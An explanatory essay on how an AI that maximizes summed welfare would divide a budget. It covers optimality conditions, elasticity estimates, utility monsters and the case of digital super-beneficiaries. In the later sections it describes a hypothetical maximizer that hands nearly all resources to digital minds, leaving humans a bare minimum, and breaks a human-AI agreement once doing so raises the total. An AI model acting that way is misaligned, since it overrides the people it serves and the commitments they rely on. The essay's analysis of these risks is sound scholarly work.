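subject to x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ ≤ B and xᵢ ≥ 0 for everyone. Any weight on a person is part of their function here, so someone with twice the weight has a function twice as steep.

In *Fairness through Social Welfare Optimization*, Chen and Hooker (2022) propose a more general version of this problem as a way to build fairness into AI systems. The designer first decides how resources turn into each person's welfare, then picks a rule for combining the welfare levels into one score. The only rule considered here is the sum.

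### The conditions for a best division

The standard method attaches a multiplier to each limit, λ for the budget and μᵢ for the rule that person i's share can't be negative. If the welfare functions are smooth, a best division satisfies five conditions, called the Karush-Kuhn-Tucker conditions.

| Condition | In words |
|---|---|
| x₁ + … + xₙ ≤ B and xᵢ ≥ 0 | The AI gives out no more than it has, and nobody gets less than nothing. |
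| λ ≥ 0 and μᵢ ≥ 0 | Loosening a limit slightly never makes the best total worse. |
| vᵢ′(xᵢ) = λ − μᵢ | Each person's marginal welfare equals the value of one more unit of budget, minus a shortfall μᵢ. |
| λ × (B − x₁ − … − xₙ) = 0 | Either the AI uses up the budget, or one more unit would be worth nothing. |
| μᵢ × xᵢ = 0 | Only a person who gets nothing can have a shortfall. |

Together, the third and fifth conditions imply the previous section's rule that everyone with a share has the same marginal welfare, λ. The shortfall measures how far an excluded person is from getting a share. If λ is 2 and the first unit would add 1.5 to someone's welfare, their shortfall is 0.5, and moving that unit to them would lower total welfare by 0.5.

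Sinha and Anastasopoulos (2018), in *A General Mechanism Design Methodology for Social Utility Maximization with Linear Constraints*, use these conditions for problems such as sharing the capacity of internet links among users. They treat the multipliers on the capacity limits as prices. To keep the exposition simple, they assume that everyone gets something at the optimum, which lets them leave out the μᵢ. That is reasonable for designing a network, but it excludes corner solutions, in which someone gets nothing.

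When all the welfare functions are concave, any division that meets the conditions is optimal. Without concavity, a poor division can also meet them, so an AI that stops searching at the first division that does may choose a poor one.

### Dividing 100 between two people

Suppose welfare is linear, with 2x for one person and x for the other. Each unit adds 2 to total welfare if it goes to the first person and 1 if it goes to the second, so the first person gets all 100. They would still get all 100 if their slope were 1.01 instead of 2. When the slopes are this close, a small error in estimating them can move the entire budget from one person to the other. With logarithmic welfare and weights of 1.01 and 1, the split stays nearly equal, at about 50.25 units for the first person and 49.75 for the second.

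If the slopes are equal, every division that uses up the budget gives the same total, so splitting it 50–50 is as good as giving one person everything. The choice then depends on something outside the objective, such as the order in which the software lists the two people. A designer who wants an equal split can add a tie-breaking rule without reducing total welfare.

When utility is linear, upper limits on shares spread the budget slightly. In an example from Chen and Hooker, a bank decides how much to lend to each mortgage applicant. An applicant's utility is the predicted probability of repayment times the size of the loan, but nobody can borrow more than they asked for. Suppose the bank has 100 to lend, and three applicants with repayment probabilities of 0.95, 0.90 and 0.85 each ask for 60. A bank that maximized the sum of utilities would lend 60 to the first, 40 to the second and nothing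 to the third. Chen and Hooker would have the bank choose a rule for combining utilities that balances efficiency with equity.

Now suppose both people have the same concave welfare function, √x. Their marginal welfare is equal only when their shares are equal, so each gets 50. Total welfare is then 14.1, compared with 10 if one person gets everything. Likewise, n people with the same concave function get 100/n each.

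*Is Equality Really about Diminishing Marginal Utility?*, a post on a discussion forum, argues that utilitarianism favors equality because of diminishing marginal utility. Equal shares avoid wasting resources on people who would gain little from them, but equality itself adds nothing to total welfare. An AI that maximizes this total therefore has no reason to keep shares equal once the welfare functions stop being concave.

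The result reverses when welfare functions are convex, meaning that marginal welfare rises with resources. If each person's welfare is x², giving one person all 100 yields a total of 10,000, while an equal split yields 5,000. The AI should therefore give everything to one person, even though the two are alike and total welfare is the same whichever person it picks. The equal split is the worst way to use the whole budget, although it also meets the conditions above, with a marginal welfare of 100 for each person.

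Increasing returns at low levels are common, though welfare that is convex everywhere is hard to imagine. Half a bridge is useless, and a short course of antibiotics may not cure an infection. Suppose an AI has 100 units of treatment to divide among ten identical patients, and a patient who receives x units gains √(x − 30) if x is more than 30 and nothing otherwise. Giving all 100 units to one patient yields a total gain of 8.4, splitting them equally between two yields 8.9, and splitting them equally among three yields only 5.5. The AI should treat two patients and give the other eight nothing. Choosing the two by lottery would give all ten the same chance without changing how many are treated.

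Finally, welfare can be satiable, meaning that beyond some point more resources add nothing or do harm. A drug that is toxic in large doses might work this way. Suppose each person's welfare is 60x − x², which peaks at 30. The AI gives both people 30 and leaves 40 unused. λ is zero because another unit of budget would help nobody. Sinha and Anastasopoulos allow for this by not assuming that more is always better.

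This case shows that the earlier claim that an AI with no consumption of its own gives away its whole budget holds only while someone can still benefit. How a designer writes the budget constraint also matters here. If the shares must add up to exactly 100, instead of at most 100, the AI must give each person 50, and total welfare drops from 1,800 to 1,000. With four people instead of two, the drug is scarce again. Each person gets 25, and one more unit would add 10 to total welfare.

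| Welfare functions | Best division of 100 | Total welfare | Value of one more unit (λ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2x and x | 100 and 0 | 200 | 2 |
| x and x | Any that uses all 100 | 100 | 1 |
| √x and √x | 50 and 50 | 14.1 | 0.07 |
| x² and x² | 100 and 0, or 0 and 100 | 10,000 | 200 |
| 60x − x² for both | 30 and 30, with 40 unused | 1,800 | 0 |

### Why concavity doesn't guarantee a share

When people have different concave welfare functions, some of them may still get nothing. Concavity means that each extra unit adds less welfare than the last, but it doesn't set a minimum for how much the first unit adds. If there are 100 units to distribute, and the first would add 1 to one person's welfare while the hundredth would still add more than 1 to another's, then the second person should get all 100.

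A person always gets a share if their marginal welfare grows without limit as their share approaches zero, as Bala's does in the lottery example. Economists call this an Inada condition. To see why, suppose the person has nothing while somebody else has a positive share. The other person's marginal welfare is finite, perhaps 1,000. The excluded person's marginal welfare is above 1,000 when their share is small enough, so moving a small enough amount to them raises the total, and the original division wasn't the best one.

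A person with a concave welfare function is guaranteed a share, whatever other people's functions are, only if their marginal welfare rises without limit as their share approaches zero. If it never goes above some number k, another person with linear welfare and a slope greater than k gets the whole budget, however large it is.

Both √x and ln x meet the condition. The guarantee depends on how steep the function is near zero, so it holds even when having nothing isn't infinitely bad. With ln x, welfare falls to negative infinity as x approaches zero, but with √x it falls only to zero.

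The difference between meeting the condition and missing it can look trivial on paper. Suppose the first person has welfare 100·ln(1 + x) and the second has ln(1 + x). Both functions are concave. The second person's marginal welfare is 1/(1 + x), which is 1 at zero and lower everywhere else. If the first person has the whole budget B, their marginal welfare is

100/(1 + B)

and the second person gets nothing as long as this is at least 1. That holds for every budget up to 99. With a larger budget, the AI sets the two marginal values equal, which gives the second person

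(B − 99)/101

At a budget of 100, the second person gets about 0.01, and at 200 they get exactly 1. If the functions are 100·ln x and ln x instead, the second person gets B/101 at every budget B.

| Budget | Second person's share with ln(1 + x) | Second person's share with ln x |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 99 | 0 | 0.98 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.99 |
| 200 | 1.00 | 1.98 |
| 1,000 | 8.92 | 9.90 |

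The extra 1 inside the logarithm can be read as one unit that the person already holds and the AI can't touch. That unit keeps them from being desperate, so their need for a gift has an upper limit. For the same reason, the giver in the previous section left out the person who already had 80, even though everyone's welfare was logarithmic.

A guaranteed share can also be tiny. If the first person has welfare 1,000,000·ln x and the second has ln x, the second person gets about 0.0001 units of a 100-unit budget. This allocation is interior, but the second person would not survive on it if they needed 20 units to live.

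### Linear in welfare, but not in resources

A welfare-summing objective is linear in welfare, so one more unit of welfare counts the same whoever gets it and however well off they already are. But an AI can't hand out welfare directly. It hands out resources, so whether it gives everything to one person also depends on how resources turn into welfare. Under the same objective, the AI gives everything to one person when welfare is 2x and x, but gives equal shares to the two people with √x.

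Consider a graph with the first person's welfare on one axis and the second person's on the other, where a curve shows every pair of welfare levels that dividing a budget of 100 can produce. If welfare is √x for both, the curve runs from (10, 0) to (0, 10), and the equal split is at (7.1, 7.1). A straight line between the ends would pass through (5, 5), so the curve bulges outwards and the highest sum is in the middle. If welfare is x² for both, the ends are at (10,000, 0) and (0, 10,000), and the equal split is at (2,500, 2,500). This curve bends inwards, so the highest sum is at either end. If welfare equals resources, the curve is a straight line and every point has the same sum.

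The way benefits are measured can accidentally make an objective linear in resources. A cost-benefit analysis that adds up everyone's gains in dollars treats a dollar as equally valuable to a billionaire and a cleaner. *The Marginal Utility of Income* (Layard, Mayraz and Nickell, 2007) suggests correcting this by multiplying each person's change in income by their marginal utility of income. The result is still a plain sum of welfare. Someone who gives priority to the worse off would combine people's welfare using a concave rule, which adds a further weighting.

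The same applies to an AI whose designers tell it to maximize total income or the total number of loans repaid. Both objectives assume that the marginal welfare from money never falls, which is false for human beings. They are therefore not utilitarian, even if the designers believe they are.

### Estimates for people

How fast marginal welfare falls is an empirical matter, and economists usually summarize it with the elasticity of marginal welfare, η. If η is the same at every level of resources, the welfare function is

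v(x) = (x^(1−η) − 1)/(1 − η)

or ln x when η = 1, and marginal welfare is x^(−η). At η = 0 the function is linear, and any η above zero makes it concave. Suppose one person has an income of $10,000 and another has $100,000. An extra dollar is worth the same to both if η is 0, ten times as much to the poorer person if η is 1, and a hundred times as much if η is 2. As Acland and Greenberg, in *The Elasticity of Marginal Utility of Income*, point out, analysts need an estimate of η before they can weight gains to rich and poor people in this way.

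Layard and colleagues estimated η from six surveys covering more than 50 countries between 1972 and 2005, with about 212,000 observations. Respondents reported their household income and rated their happiness or life satisfaction, and the researchers converted the ratings to a scale from 0 to 10. They then looked for the value of η at which income best predicted the ratings, holding age, sex, education, marital status and employment constant.

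The six surveys gave values between 1.19 and 1.34. The combined estimate was 1.26, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.16 to 1.37. Separate estimates by sex, age and education were all consistent with it. The agreement among the surveys is the most impressive part of the study, since they differ in language, wording and number of possible answers.

The method assumes that reported happiness is a fair measure of welfare. If people bunch their answers near the top of the scale, two people who both answer 9 might differ greatly in welfare, and η would come out too high. Layard and colleagues found that ratings varied less from year to year among happier people, which suggests some compression at the top, but correcting for it only lowered the estimate to 1.24. A more basic assumption is that people with the same welfare give the same answer on average, whatever their income, and the surveys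 alone can't test that.

Groom and Maddison (2018), in *New Estimates of the Elasticity of Marginal Utility for the UK*, relied mostly on behaviour instead. One of their methods uses income tax. If the government wants every taxpayer to give up the same amount of welfare, a more progressive tax implies that it believes marginal welfare falls faster as income rises. Other methods use household spending over time, the demand for food, and purchases of insurance, which strictly speaking measure attitudes to risk. They pooled the results with the British estimate from Layard and colleagues.

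| Method | Estimate of η | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Income tax, current schedules | 1.52 | 0.05 |
| Income tax, schedules since 1948 | 1.57 | 0.48 |
| Household spending over time | 1.58 | 0.21 |
| Demand for food | 3.57 | 2.19 |
| Demand for insurance | 2.19 | 0.24 |
| Reported well-being | 1.32 | 0.17 |

The pooled estimate of η is 1.53, with a confidence interval of 1.44 to 1.61. Pooling in a way that allows for real differences between the methods gives 1.59, with a wider interval of 1.36 to 1.83. Judging by the standard errors, about 85 percent of the weight in the first estimate comes from a single row, current tax schedules, which at least partly reflect the judgement of politicians. Leaving that row out raises the estimate only to 1.60, so the conclusion that η is above 1 in Britain doesn't depend on it.

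HM Treasury's *Green Book supplementary guidance discounting* cites both of these studies but assumes that η is 1.0. The Treasury uses η to compare benefits to people today with benefits to people in the future, who will probably be richer. In June 2026, *Green Book Discount Rate Review* (Freeman and Groom, 2026), an independent report for the Treasury, put the most likely range for the UK at 1 to 1.5 and recommended 1.25.

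That figure is more a policy judgement than a new measurement. Freeman and Groom considered tax schedules, reported well-being, experiments and expert opinion, and treated none as decisive. They also wanted one number that could be used both to compare generations and to compare rich and poor people today.

The remaining disagreement makes little difference to who gets a share when an AI divides money among people with ordinary incomes. At any of these values, people who benefit equally from money should end up with equal amounts. If one person has twice as much as another, an extra dollar is worth between 2 and 2.9 times as much to the poorer one, so the AI should help the poorer person first.

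### Great wealth, extreme poverty and other minds

The disagreement matters much more when differences in wealth are very large. The table below gives the value of an extra unit to the poorer of two people, as a multiple of its value to the richer one.

| η | Richer person has twice as much | Ten times as much | A million times as much |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 (HM Treasury) | 2.0 | 10 | 1 million |
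| 1.25 (Freeman and Groom) | 2.4 | 18 | 32 million |
| 1.26 (Layard and colleagues) | 2.4 | 18 | 36 million |
| 1.53 (Groom and Maddison) | 2.9 | 34 | 1.5 billion |

The figures in the last column assume that η stays the same over a range of incomes that nobody has studied. Layard and colleagues studied only people aged 30 to 55, and left out the 5 percent at each extreme whose incomes were furthest from what their circumstances would predict. Among these outliers, they found no clear relationship between income and happiness, which they attributed mainly to reporting errors and temporary changes in income.

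When η = 1, each doubling of a person's wealth adds the same amount of welfare, so there is no limit to the welfare that wealth can add, but when η is above 1 there is a limit. With η = 1.26, for example, infinite wealth would add only about six times as much welfare as the first doubling. If η stayed at 1.26 at every level of wealth, an AI with an enormous budget could do almost all the good that money can do for people by making everyone moderately rich. But a survey of people with ordinary incomes can't establish whether there is a limit, because much greater wealth might buy things that aren't for sale today, such as an extra century of healthy life. Marginal welfare could then fall more slowly or even rise for a while.

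The evidence is no better at the lowest incomes, and the guarantee of a share depends on what happens there. The formula with constant η makes the first unit infinitely valuable to someone with nothing. Suppose we change it slightly by adding $1,000 to everyone's income before calculating their welfare. With η = 1.26 in the formula, the measured elasticity would be 1.20 at an income of $20,000 and 1.25 at $200,000, both well inside the confidence interval. But the first dollar given to someone with nothing would be worth only about 46 times as much as a dollar given to someone with $20,000. The two formulas are hard to distinguish using survey data of this kind, but only the one with constant η guarantees everyone a share.

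Making one person richer is also different from making everyone richer. Layard and colleagues compared people within the same country and year, and they note that their results don't show whether average happiness changes over time. If people benefit from a higher income partly because they have more than their neighbours, an AI that raised every income at once would produce less welfare than the estimates imply.

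No estimates of this kind exist for animals or possible artificial minds, because the method requires subjects who can rate their lives on a common scale. We have little reason to expect the human figure to apply to them. A person has one body and 24 hours in a day, which limits how much they can enjoy. An animal may need very little food and shelter before more of either stops improving its welfare.

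A digital mind might not have a comparable limit. A comment on *Is Equality Really about Diminishing Marginal Utility?* describes a hypothetical being whose brain consists of a vast number of parallel processes, each about as intelligent as a human. The being adds more processes as it consumes more. If each new process needs the same resources and is as well off as the last, the being's total welfare is linear in resources.

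Suppose an AI divides its budget between a person with welfare √x and a being with welfare 0.1x to maximize their total welfare. The first 25 units go to the person because each adds more welfare there. By then the person's marginal welfare has fallen to 0.1, so every further unit goes to the other being. The person gets 25 units whether the budget is 100 or 1 million, so their share falls from a quarter to 0.0025%.

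## Utility monsters and unequal ability to benefit

Philosophers call a being that takes nearly everything in this way a *utility monster*. The name comes from Robert Nozick, who used the idea as an objection to utilitarianism.

Nozick (1974) introduced the utility monster in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* while discussing how people should treat animals. He had just described utilitarianism as a table in which each row is a policy, each column is an individual, and each entry is that individual's welfare under that policy. The utilitarian adds up each row and picks the policy with the highest sum. Every individual, person or animal, counts once, but one with large entries has more effect on the result.

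Suppose there are 30 units to divide among two people, who gain 1 from each unit, and a being that gains 100.

| Policy | First person | Second person | Monster | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Split between the two people | 15 | 15 | 0 | 30 |
| Split equally among all three | 10 | 10 | 1,000 | 1,020 |
| Everything to the monster | 0 | 0 | 3,000 | 3,000 |

### Nozick's argument

Nozick's argument takes only two sentences in the book. It has four premises:

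1. Utilitarianism tells us to do whatever produces the greatest sum of welfare.
2. There could be a being that gains enormously more from any sacrifice by others than those others lose.
3. If that being existed, sacrificing everyone else to it would produce the greatest sum.
4. Sacrificing everyone else to it would be unacceptable.

Utilitarianism therefore gives the wrong answer in at least one possible case. The third premise follows from the second because, if every transfer to the monster raises the total, maximizing the total means continuing until the others have nothing left.

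The word "any" in the second premise means that the monster must gain more than other people lose even when it takes their last unit. The being with welfare 0.1x doesn't meet this condition, since the person with welfare √x keeps 25 units. No being with finite marginal welfare meets it if people's own marginal welfare rises without limit near zero.

Nozick also treated people as utility monsters in relation to animals. If people always gained much more from sacrificing an animal than the animal lost, a utilitarian rule for animals would almost always require or allow the sacrifice. He thought this would make animals too subordinate to people.

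### Can anyone imagine the monster's life?

The philosopher Derek Parfit attacked the second premise in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). Giving one being all of humanity's resources would produce the greatest sum only if its life were millions of times as much worth living as anyone else's. Parfit asks readers to think of the luckiest person they know and then imagine a life a million times better. The gap would have to resemble the one between our lives and those of barely conscious creatures. He suggests that in the presence of such a god-like being, we might start to doubt our right to equality with it.

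In the book, Parfit grants that the reply has some force but says that even a deeply impossible case can partly test a moral principle. Two years later, in *Overpopulation and the Quality of Life*, Parfit (1986) is slightly firmer. He says that nobody can imagine such a life even dimly, and that we can't test a principle on a case we can't imagine.

The earlier version is more defensible because the argument depends on what the monster gains from a unit, which we can understand without knowing what its life is like. Parfit's "millions" also depend on the size of the budget. If a being gets 1.01 from each unit and people get 1, its life would need to be as good as billions of human lives only if it received the resources of billions of people. An AI that divides 100 units between them would still give the being everything, and we can easily imagine someone who benefits 1 percent more.

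Parfit gave the best-known counter-reply, in which the utility monster is an enormous population rather than a single being with an extraordinarily good life. Its members' lives are barely worth living and contain nothing but "muzak and potatoes", but together they could have more welfare than ten billion people with excellent lives. This population is therefore also a utility monster, and one we can imagine. We could never produce it from a limited stock of resources, but Parfit regards this obstacle as merely technical and thinks it doesn't weaken the example as a test.

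He also quotes the writer Mackay, who compared sentient beings to boilers. An engineer chooses the boilers that turn coal into steam most efficiently, and Mackay wrote that justice likewise requires choosing the beings that are best at turning resources into happiness. Parfit says we could call this a grotesque distortion of morality. An AI with a welfare-summing objective does roughly the same thing when it compares recipients' marginal welfare.

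Another counter-reply comes from Barta (2021), who points out in *A Bestiary of Utility Monsters* that if people can create artificial minds that feel, they may one day be able to create a utility monster. On a utilitarian view, they might then be obliged to create one.

### Which welfare functions make a monster

Barta sorts utility monsters into five types by the shape of their welfare functions. He compares each with an ordinary person whose marginal welfare falls until they have all they want. To see what these types imply for an AI's budget, suppose the ordinary person's welfare from x units is 60x − x², which peaks at x = 30.

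| Barta's type | Shape of the monster's welfare | Example | Person's share of 100 | Person's share of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Universal | Steep straight line | 70x | 0 | 0 |
| Sub-optimal | Shallow straight line | 20x | 20 | 20 |
| Para-optimal | Always rising, towards a limit | 5,000x/(x + 24) | 24 | 29.9 |
| Optimal | Rises to a peak, then falls | 120x − x² | 30 | 30 |
| Supra-optimal | Rises ever faster | 0.1x² | 22.2 | 0 |

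Only the universal type is Nozick's monster. It gains 70 from every unit, more than the almost 60 the person gains from their first, so the person never gets anything. Barta's example is someone whose implant drains their stomach as they eat, so that they never feel full or stop enjoying food. His sub-optimal monster resembles a king who lets his peasants eat, but never enough to satisfy them, while his court gorges on the rest. The optimal monster just has a larger appetite. With a budget of 100, it gets 60 units, the person gets the full 30, and 10 are left over.

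Barta expects a supra-optimal monster to leave people alone until they are satisfied and only then to take everything else. This happens if an AI hands out units one at a time and never takes any back. An AI that plans the whole division treats the person worse, because it can leave them with less when its budget is larger. With a budget of 30, it gives the person all 30 units. With 100, it gives them 22.2, and with 300 or more it gives them nothing, because the monster's last units are worth more than the person's first.

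Barta tries to rule out the dangerous types, first by arguing that a being whose welfare always rises with resources demands an infinite amount, and that nobody can have a duty to do the impossible. He then concedes that the monster might demand only what is available. For an AI, this concession defeats the first argument, because the AI's budget is finite and a being can be a monster if its welfare rises linearly over just that range. He also argues that constant marginal welfare is psychologically odd, because it requires a mind that consumption never changes. This argument is more convincing for one fixed mind than for a being that grows by adding new processes, each as well off as the last.

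### A linear monster beside people with logarithmic welfare

Suppose each ordinary person has welfare ln x and the monster has welfare x, so that its marginal welfare is always 1. A person's marginal welfare, 1/x, is above 1 until they have one unit and below 1 afterwards. The AI therefore gives each person 1 unit and gives the rest to the monster.

With ten people and a budget of 10 or less, the people share the budget equally and the monster gets nothing. With a budget of 100, the people get 10 units between them and the monster gets 90. With a budget of 1 million, the people still get 10 and the monster gets 999,990. In Barta's terms, this monster is sub-optimal, since above a budget of 10 everyone gets something and only the monster gets more as the budget grows.

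Whether one unit is comfort or starvation depends on how steep the monster's line is. If the monster gains m from each unit, each person keeps 1/m, so a monster with a slope of 100 leaves them 0.01 each. For people with a different elasticity of marginal welfare η, the amount each keeps is

m^(−1/η)

At η = 2 and a slope of 100, this is 0.1 rather than 0.01. People whose marginal welfare falls faster lose less to the monster, because the welfare they lose per unit rises faster as more is taken from them.

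The allocation also depends on who already owns the resources. If the ten people hold 50 units each and the AI can only give, it gives its entire budget to the monster and each person keeps their 50. A planner that can also take would remove 49 units from each person.

### Two meanings of "100 times better at benefiting"

People often describe a utility monster as a being that is, say, 100 times better than a human at turning resources into welfare. This description can mean two things, which lead to different divisions of resources.

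A being with a *welfare multiplier* feels everything more strongly, like someone who enjoys every meal 100 times as intensely. If an ordinary person gets welfare v(x) from x units of resources, this being gets w × v(x), with w = 100. A being with a *resource multiplier* gets more use out of each unit, like someone who pays a hundredth of the usual price for food. It gets v(ex), where e is its efficiency, so with e = 100 one unit does for it what 100 units do for an ordinary person.

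With a constant elasticity η, an ordinary person's marginal welfare is x^(−η). The welfare multiplier raises this to w × x^(−η). Setting everyone's marginal welfare equal gives shares proportional to

w^(1/η)

The resource multiplier has two opposite effects. Each unit goes further, which multiplies marginal welfare by e. But the being also acts as if it had e times as many resources already, which lowers marginal welfare by a factor of e^η. The result is e^(1−η) × x^(−η), so shares are proportional to

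e^((1−η)/η)

| η | Efficient being's share to ordinary person's, welfare multiplier of 100 | The same, resource multiplier of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10,000 to 1 | 100 to 1 |
| 1 | 100 to 1 | 1 to 1 |
| 1.25 | 40 to 1 | 1 to 2.5 |
| 2 | 10 to 1 | 1 to 10 |

At η = 1, the two effects of a resource multiplier cancel exactly, because ln(100x) is ln x plus a constant, and the constant doesn't change the value of another unit. When η is above 1, the efficient being gets less than the ordinary person, because it is already so well supplied that more resources hardly help it. If an AI divides 110 units at η = 2, the efficient being gets 10 and the ordinary person gets 100, but the efficient being is still better off, because its 10 units give it as much welfare as 1,000 would give the ordinary person.

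Most estimates of η for humans are above 1. If a digital mind's marginal welfare falls at a similar rate, merely needing fewer resources for the same life gives it a weaker claim to the next unit. With either multiplier, everyone gets a share as long as η is above zero. For a true monster to take everything, its welfare function must have a different shape, as in Barta's straight lines, or the ordinary person's marginal welfare must stay finite as their resources approach zero.

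### Schools and disability

People differ in how much they benefit from resources, so governments already face a milder version of this problem. In *A Utilitarian Approach to the Concept of Equality in Public Expenditures* (*Quarterly Journal of Economics*, 1971), the economist Kenneth Arrow considered people who differ in their ability to benefit from public spending, and treated equality of inputs separately from equality of outputs. In a school, equal inputs would mean spending the same on every pupil, and equal outputs would mean bringing every pupil to the same level.

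Suppose a school has 100 hours of tuition to divide between two pupils, one of whom learns twice as much per hour, and that welfare depends only on how much each pupil learns. The faster pupil then has a resource multiplier of 2.

| Rule | Hours for faster pupil | Hours for slower pupil | Learning, faster and slower |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal inputs | 50 | 50 | 100 and 50 |
| Greatest total welfare, η = 1 | 50 | 50 | 100 and 50 |
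| Greatest total welfare, η = 2 | 41.4 | 58.6 | 82.8 and 58.6 |
| Equal outputs | 33.3 | 66.7 | 66.7 and 66.7 |

At η = 1, maximizing total welfare produces equal inputs. As η rises, the division moves towards equal outputs but never reaches them. If the faster pupil instead learned at the same speed as the other but got twice as much welfare from everything they learned, the η = 2 row would be reversed, and they would get 58.6 hours to the other's 41.4. An AI that knows only that one pupil "benefits twice as much" can't tell which of these divisions is right.

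In the 1970s, the economist Amartya Sen argued against utilitarianism using a case in which a disabled person gets half as much welfare as someone else from any given income. If their incomes are equal, the disabled person is already worse off. A utilitarian would make them even worse off by moving some of their income to the other person, who would get more welfare from it.

Sen's case relies on a welfare multiplier of one half. Disability can enter the calculation in other ways. For example, each unit of income might buy the disabled person only half as much, or the first 20 units might pay for care and equipment that the other person doesn't need.

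| Effect of the disability | Disabled person's share of 100, η = 1 | Disabled person's share of 100, η = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Halves the welfare from any income | 33.3 | 41.4 |
| Halves what each unit of income can do | 50 | 58.6 |
| Uses up the first 20 units | 60 | 60 |

Many real disabilities involve extra costs, as in the last row, and there maximizing the sum of welfare means giving the disabled person more. An AI that treated those costs as a reduced ability to enjoy life would give them less. Better measurement avoids that mistake, but if someone really does get half as much welfare as others from any income, maximizing the sum still means giving them less, which Sen thought was wrong. His case is harder to dismiss than Nozick's because Parfit's reply doesn't apply to it, since everyone can imagine a person who gets half as much out of life.

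### How digital minds could become super-beneficiaries

In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (2020), Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom argue that digital minds could differ from us far more than people differ from each other. They avoid the word "monster" because it is insulting to beings that might live extraordinarily good lives. They use *super-beneficiary* for a being that is superhumanly efficient at deriving well-being from resources, and *super-patient* for one whose interests count for more because it has a higher moral status, even if it gains no more welfare than a human would.

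They describe nine routes to superhuman welfare per unit of resources, and each changes the AI's problem in a different way.

| Route | What might make it possible | Main change to the AI's problem |
|---|---|---|
| Reproductive capacity | Software can be copied quickly | More recipients |
| Cost of living | No need for food, housing or a healthy climate | Resource multiplier, and room for more recipients |
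| Subjective speed | Faster hardware fits more experience into a year | Almost constant marginal welfare at first |
| Hedonic skew | Pleasure without boredom or tolerance | Marginal welfare falls more slowly |
| Hedonic range | Pleasures beyond anything a human brain can feel | Welfare multiplier |
| Inexpensive preferences | Wishes that are trivially easy to satisfy | Welfare peaks very early |
| Preference strength | Wishes stronger than any human's | Welfare multiplier, if strengths are comparable |
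| Objective goods | Superhuman knowledge, virtue, friendship or achievement | A much higher ceiling on welfare |
| Mind scale | Welfare may grow faster or slower than a mind's cost | Favours a few giant minds or many tiny ones |

The argument for hedonic range draws on evolution. A fire can end an animal's chances of reproducing within moments, while no single meal or sexual encounter could improve them nearly as much. Evolution may therefore have made the worst pains more intense than the best pleasures. Engineers would be free to build a mind whose pleasures were as intense as our worst pains.

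A mind that can use extra resources to increase its subjective speed comes closest to Nozick's utility monster. Running twice as fast gives it twice as much experience per calendar year and, at low speeds, takes roughly twice the hardware, so its welfare per year is nearly linear in resources. Shulman and Bostrom expect the cost of extra speed to rise as hardware approaches the limits of technology, so welfare would eventually grow more slowly than resources.

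Some of the other routes give a single mind very little. Shulman and Bostrom imagine that the energy needed to sustain a human for a month could sustain ten digital minds for a year, a resource multiplier of 120. At η = 1.25, one such mind should get only about 38 percent of a human's share. A mind that only wants someone to press a red button once needs nothing after that. Minds like these should get a large share of a budget only if there are a great many of them.

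Shulman and Bostrom argue that having so many routes makes it likelier that at least one will work. This is reasonable where the routes depend on different theories of well-being, since someone who rejects the view that pleasure is what matters may still accept that achievement does. But all nine routes fail if no AI ever has welfare that counts morally. Shulman and Bostrom assume that a suitably designed AI could be conscious.

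Non-utilitarians face this difficulty too. Shulman and Bostrom consider a basic income that pays every person and every digital mind the same amount. If digital minds multiply quickly, the payment falls below what a human needs to survive. If the state instead aims for equal benefits, most of the money goes to digital minds, because the amount that buys a human one more day might buy a digital mind a year.

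### All, nothing or 0.01 percent

From what they call a simple utilitarian perspective, Shulman and Bostrom accept Nozick's third premise outright. If super-beneficiaries exist, we ought to transfer all resources to them and let humanity perish once we are no longer useful. They don't recommend this. Instead, they compare three policies:

- A gives humans 100 percent of resources.
- B gives super-beneficiaries 100 percent.
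- C gives super-beneficiaries 99.99 percent and humans 0.01 percent.

"Sharing the World with Digital Minds" compares three policies: A gives all resources to humans, B gives all resources to super-beneficiaries, and C gives 99.99 percent to super-beneficiaries and 0.01 percent to humans. According to the paper, C is about 99.99 percent as good as B for a utilitarian and may be more than 90 percent as good as A for ordinary humans. The first figure follows if super-beneficiaries' welfare is proportional to their resources, because losing 0.01 percent of the resources then reduces their welfare by 0.01 percent.

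The second figure depends on how rich the future is and how fast human marginal welfare falls. Suppose the human population stays the same and humans start from their present resources. Under policy C, they get 0.0001 of the future total, so the total has to grow 10,000-fold to leave them where they are now. The table shows how much of the welfare gain from policy A they would still get under policy C.

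| Future resources, as a multiple of what humans have now | Humans' resources under C, as a multiple of now | η = 1 | η = 1.25 | η = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 thousand | 1 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 1 million | 100 | 33% | 71% | 99% |
| 100 million | 10,000 | 50% | 91% | over 99% |
| 10 billion | 1 million | 60% | 97% | over 99% |

At η = 1, the claim holds only if the future has 10^40 times our present resources. At η = 1.25, roughly 100 million times is enough, and at η = 2, 100,000 times. The percentages would be higher if they included the welfare people already have, since C preserves it in every row. Shulman and Bostrom expect a future many orders of magnitude richer, so the claim is plausible, but it depends on human welfare levelling off at wealth nobody has ever had. It also assumes that people care about what they can consume. Someone who wants humans to remain in charge of the world's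 future would rank C far below A.

A plain maximizer would still not choose C, because it takes the best available option even when another is 99.99 percent as good. If the super-beneficiaries gain more from the last 0.01 percent than humans do, moving it to them raises the total, however slightly, so the maximizer moves it. If humans' marginal welfare rises without limit as their resources approach zero, the maximizer leaves them something, but a fixed amount rather than a fixed percentage. In the example with ten people who keep one unit each, 0.01 percent is the optimal share for them only when the budget is 100,000 units. With a budget of 1 billion, policy C would give them 100,000 units, but the maximizer would still leave them only 10.

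Shulman and Bostrom defend C as a compromise to agree on before super-beneficiaries exist. It hedges against being wrong about morality, accommodates different moral views, and gives both sides a reason to cooperate. They think it will be harder to keep the agreement afterwards, when digital minds may outnumber and outpace humans. Among other things, they suggest creating a large majority of digital minds that want to preserve the agreement. An AI that only maximizes total welfare couldn't belong to that majority, because it would have a reason to break the agreement as soon as doing so raised the total.

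### The dispute over utilitarians in AI companies

*Suicidal Compassion*, a commentary published by AI Frontiers in September 2026, warns that many influential employees of AI companies hold or lean towards total utilitarianism. If AIs turn out to be sentient and to get more pleasure per watt than humans do, the theory would imply that AIs should replace humans. A forum post about the commentary, *Utilitarianism / Extinction / EA's*, attributes it to Dan Hendrycks.

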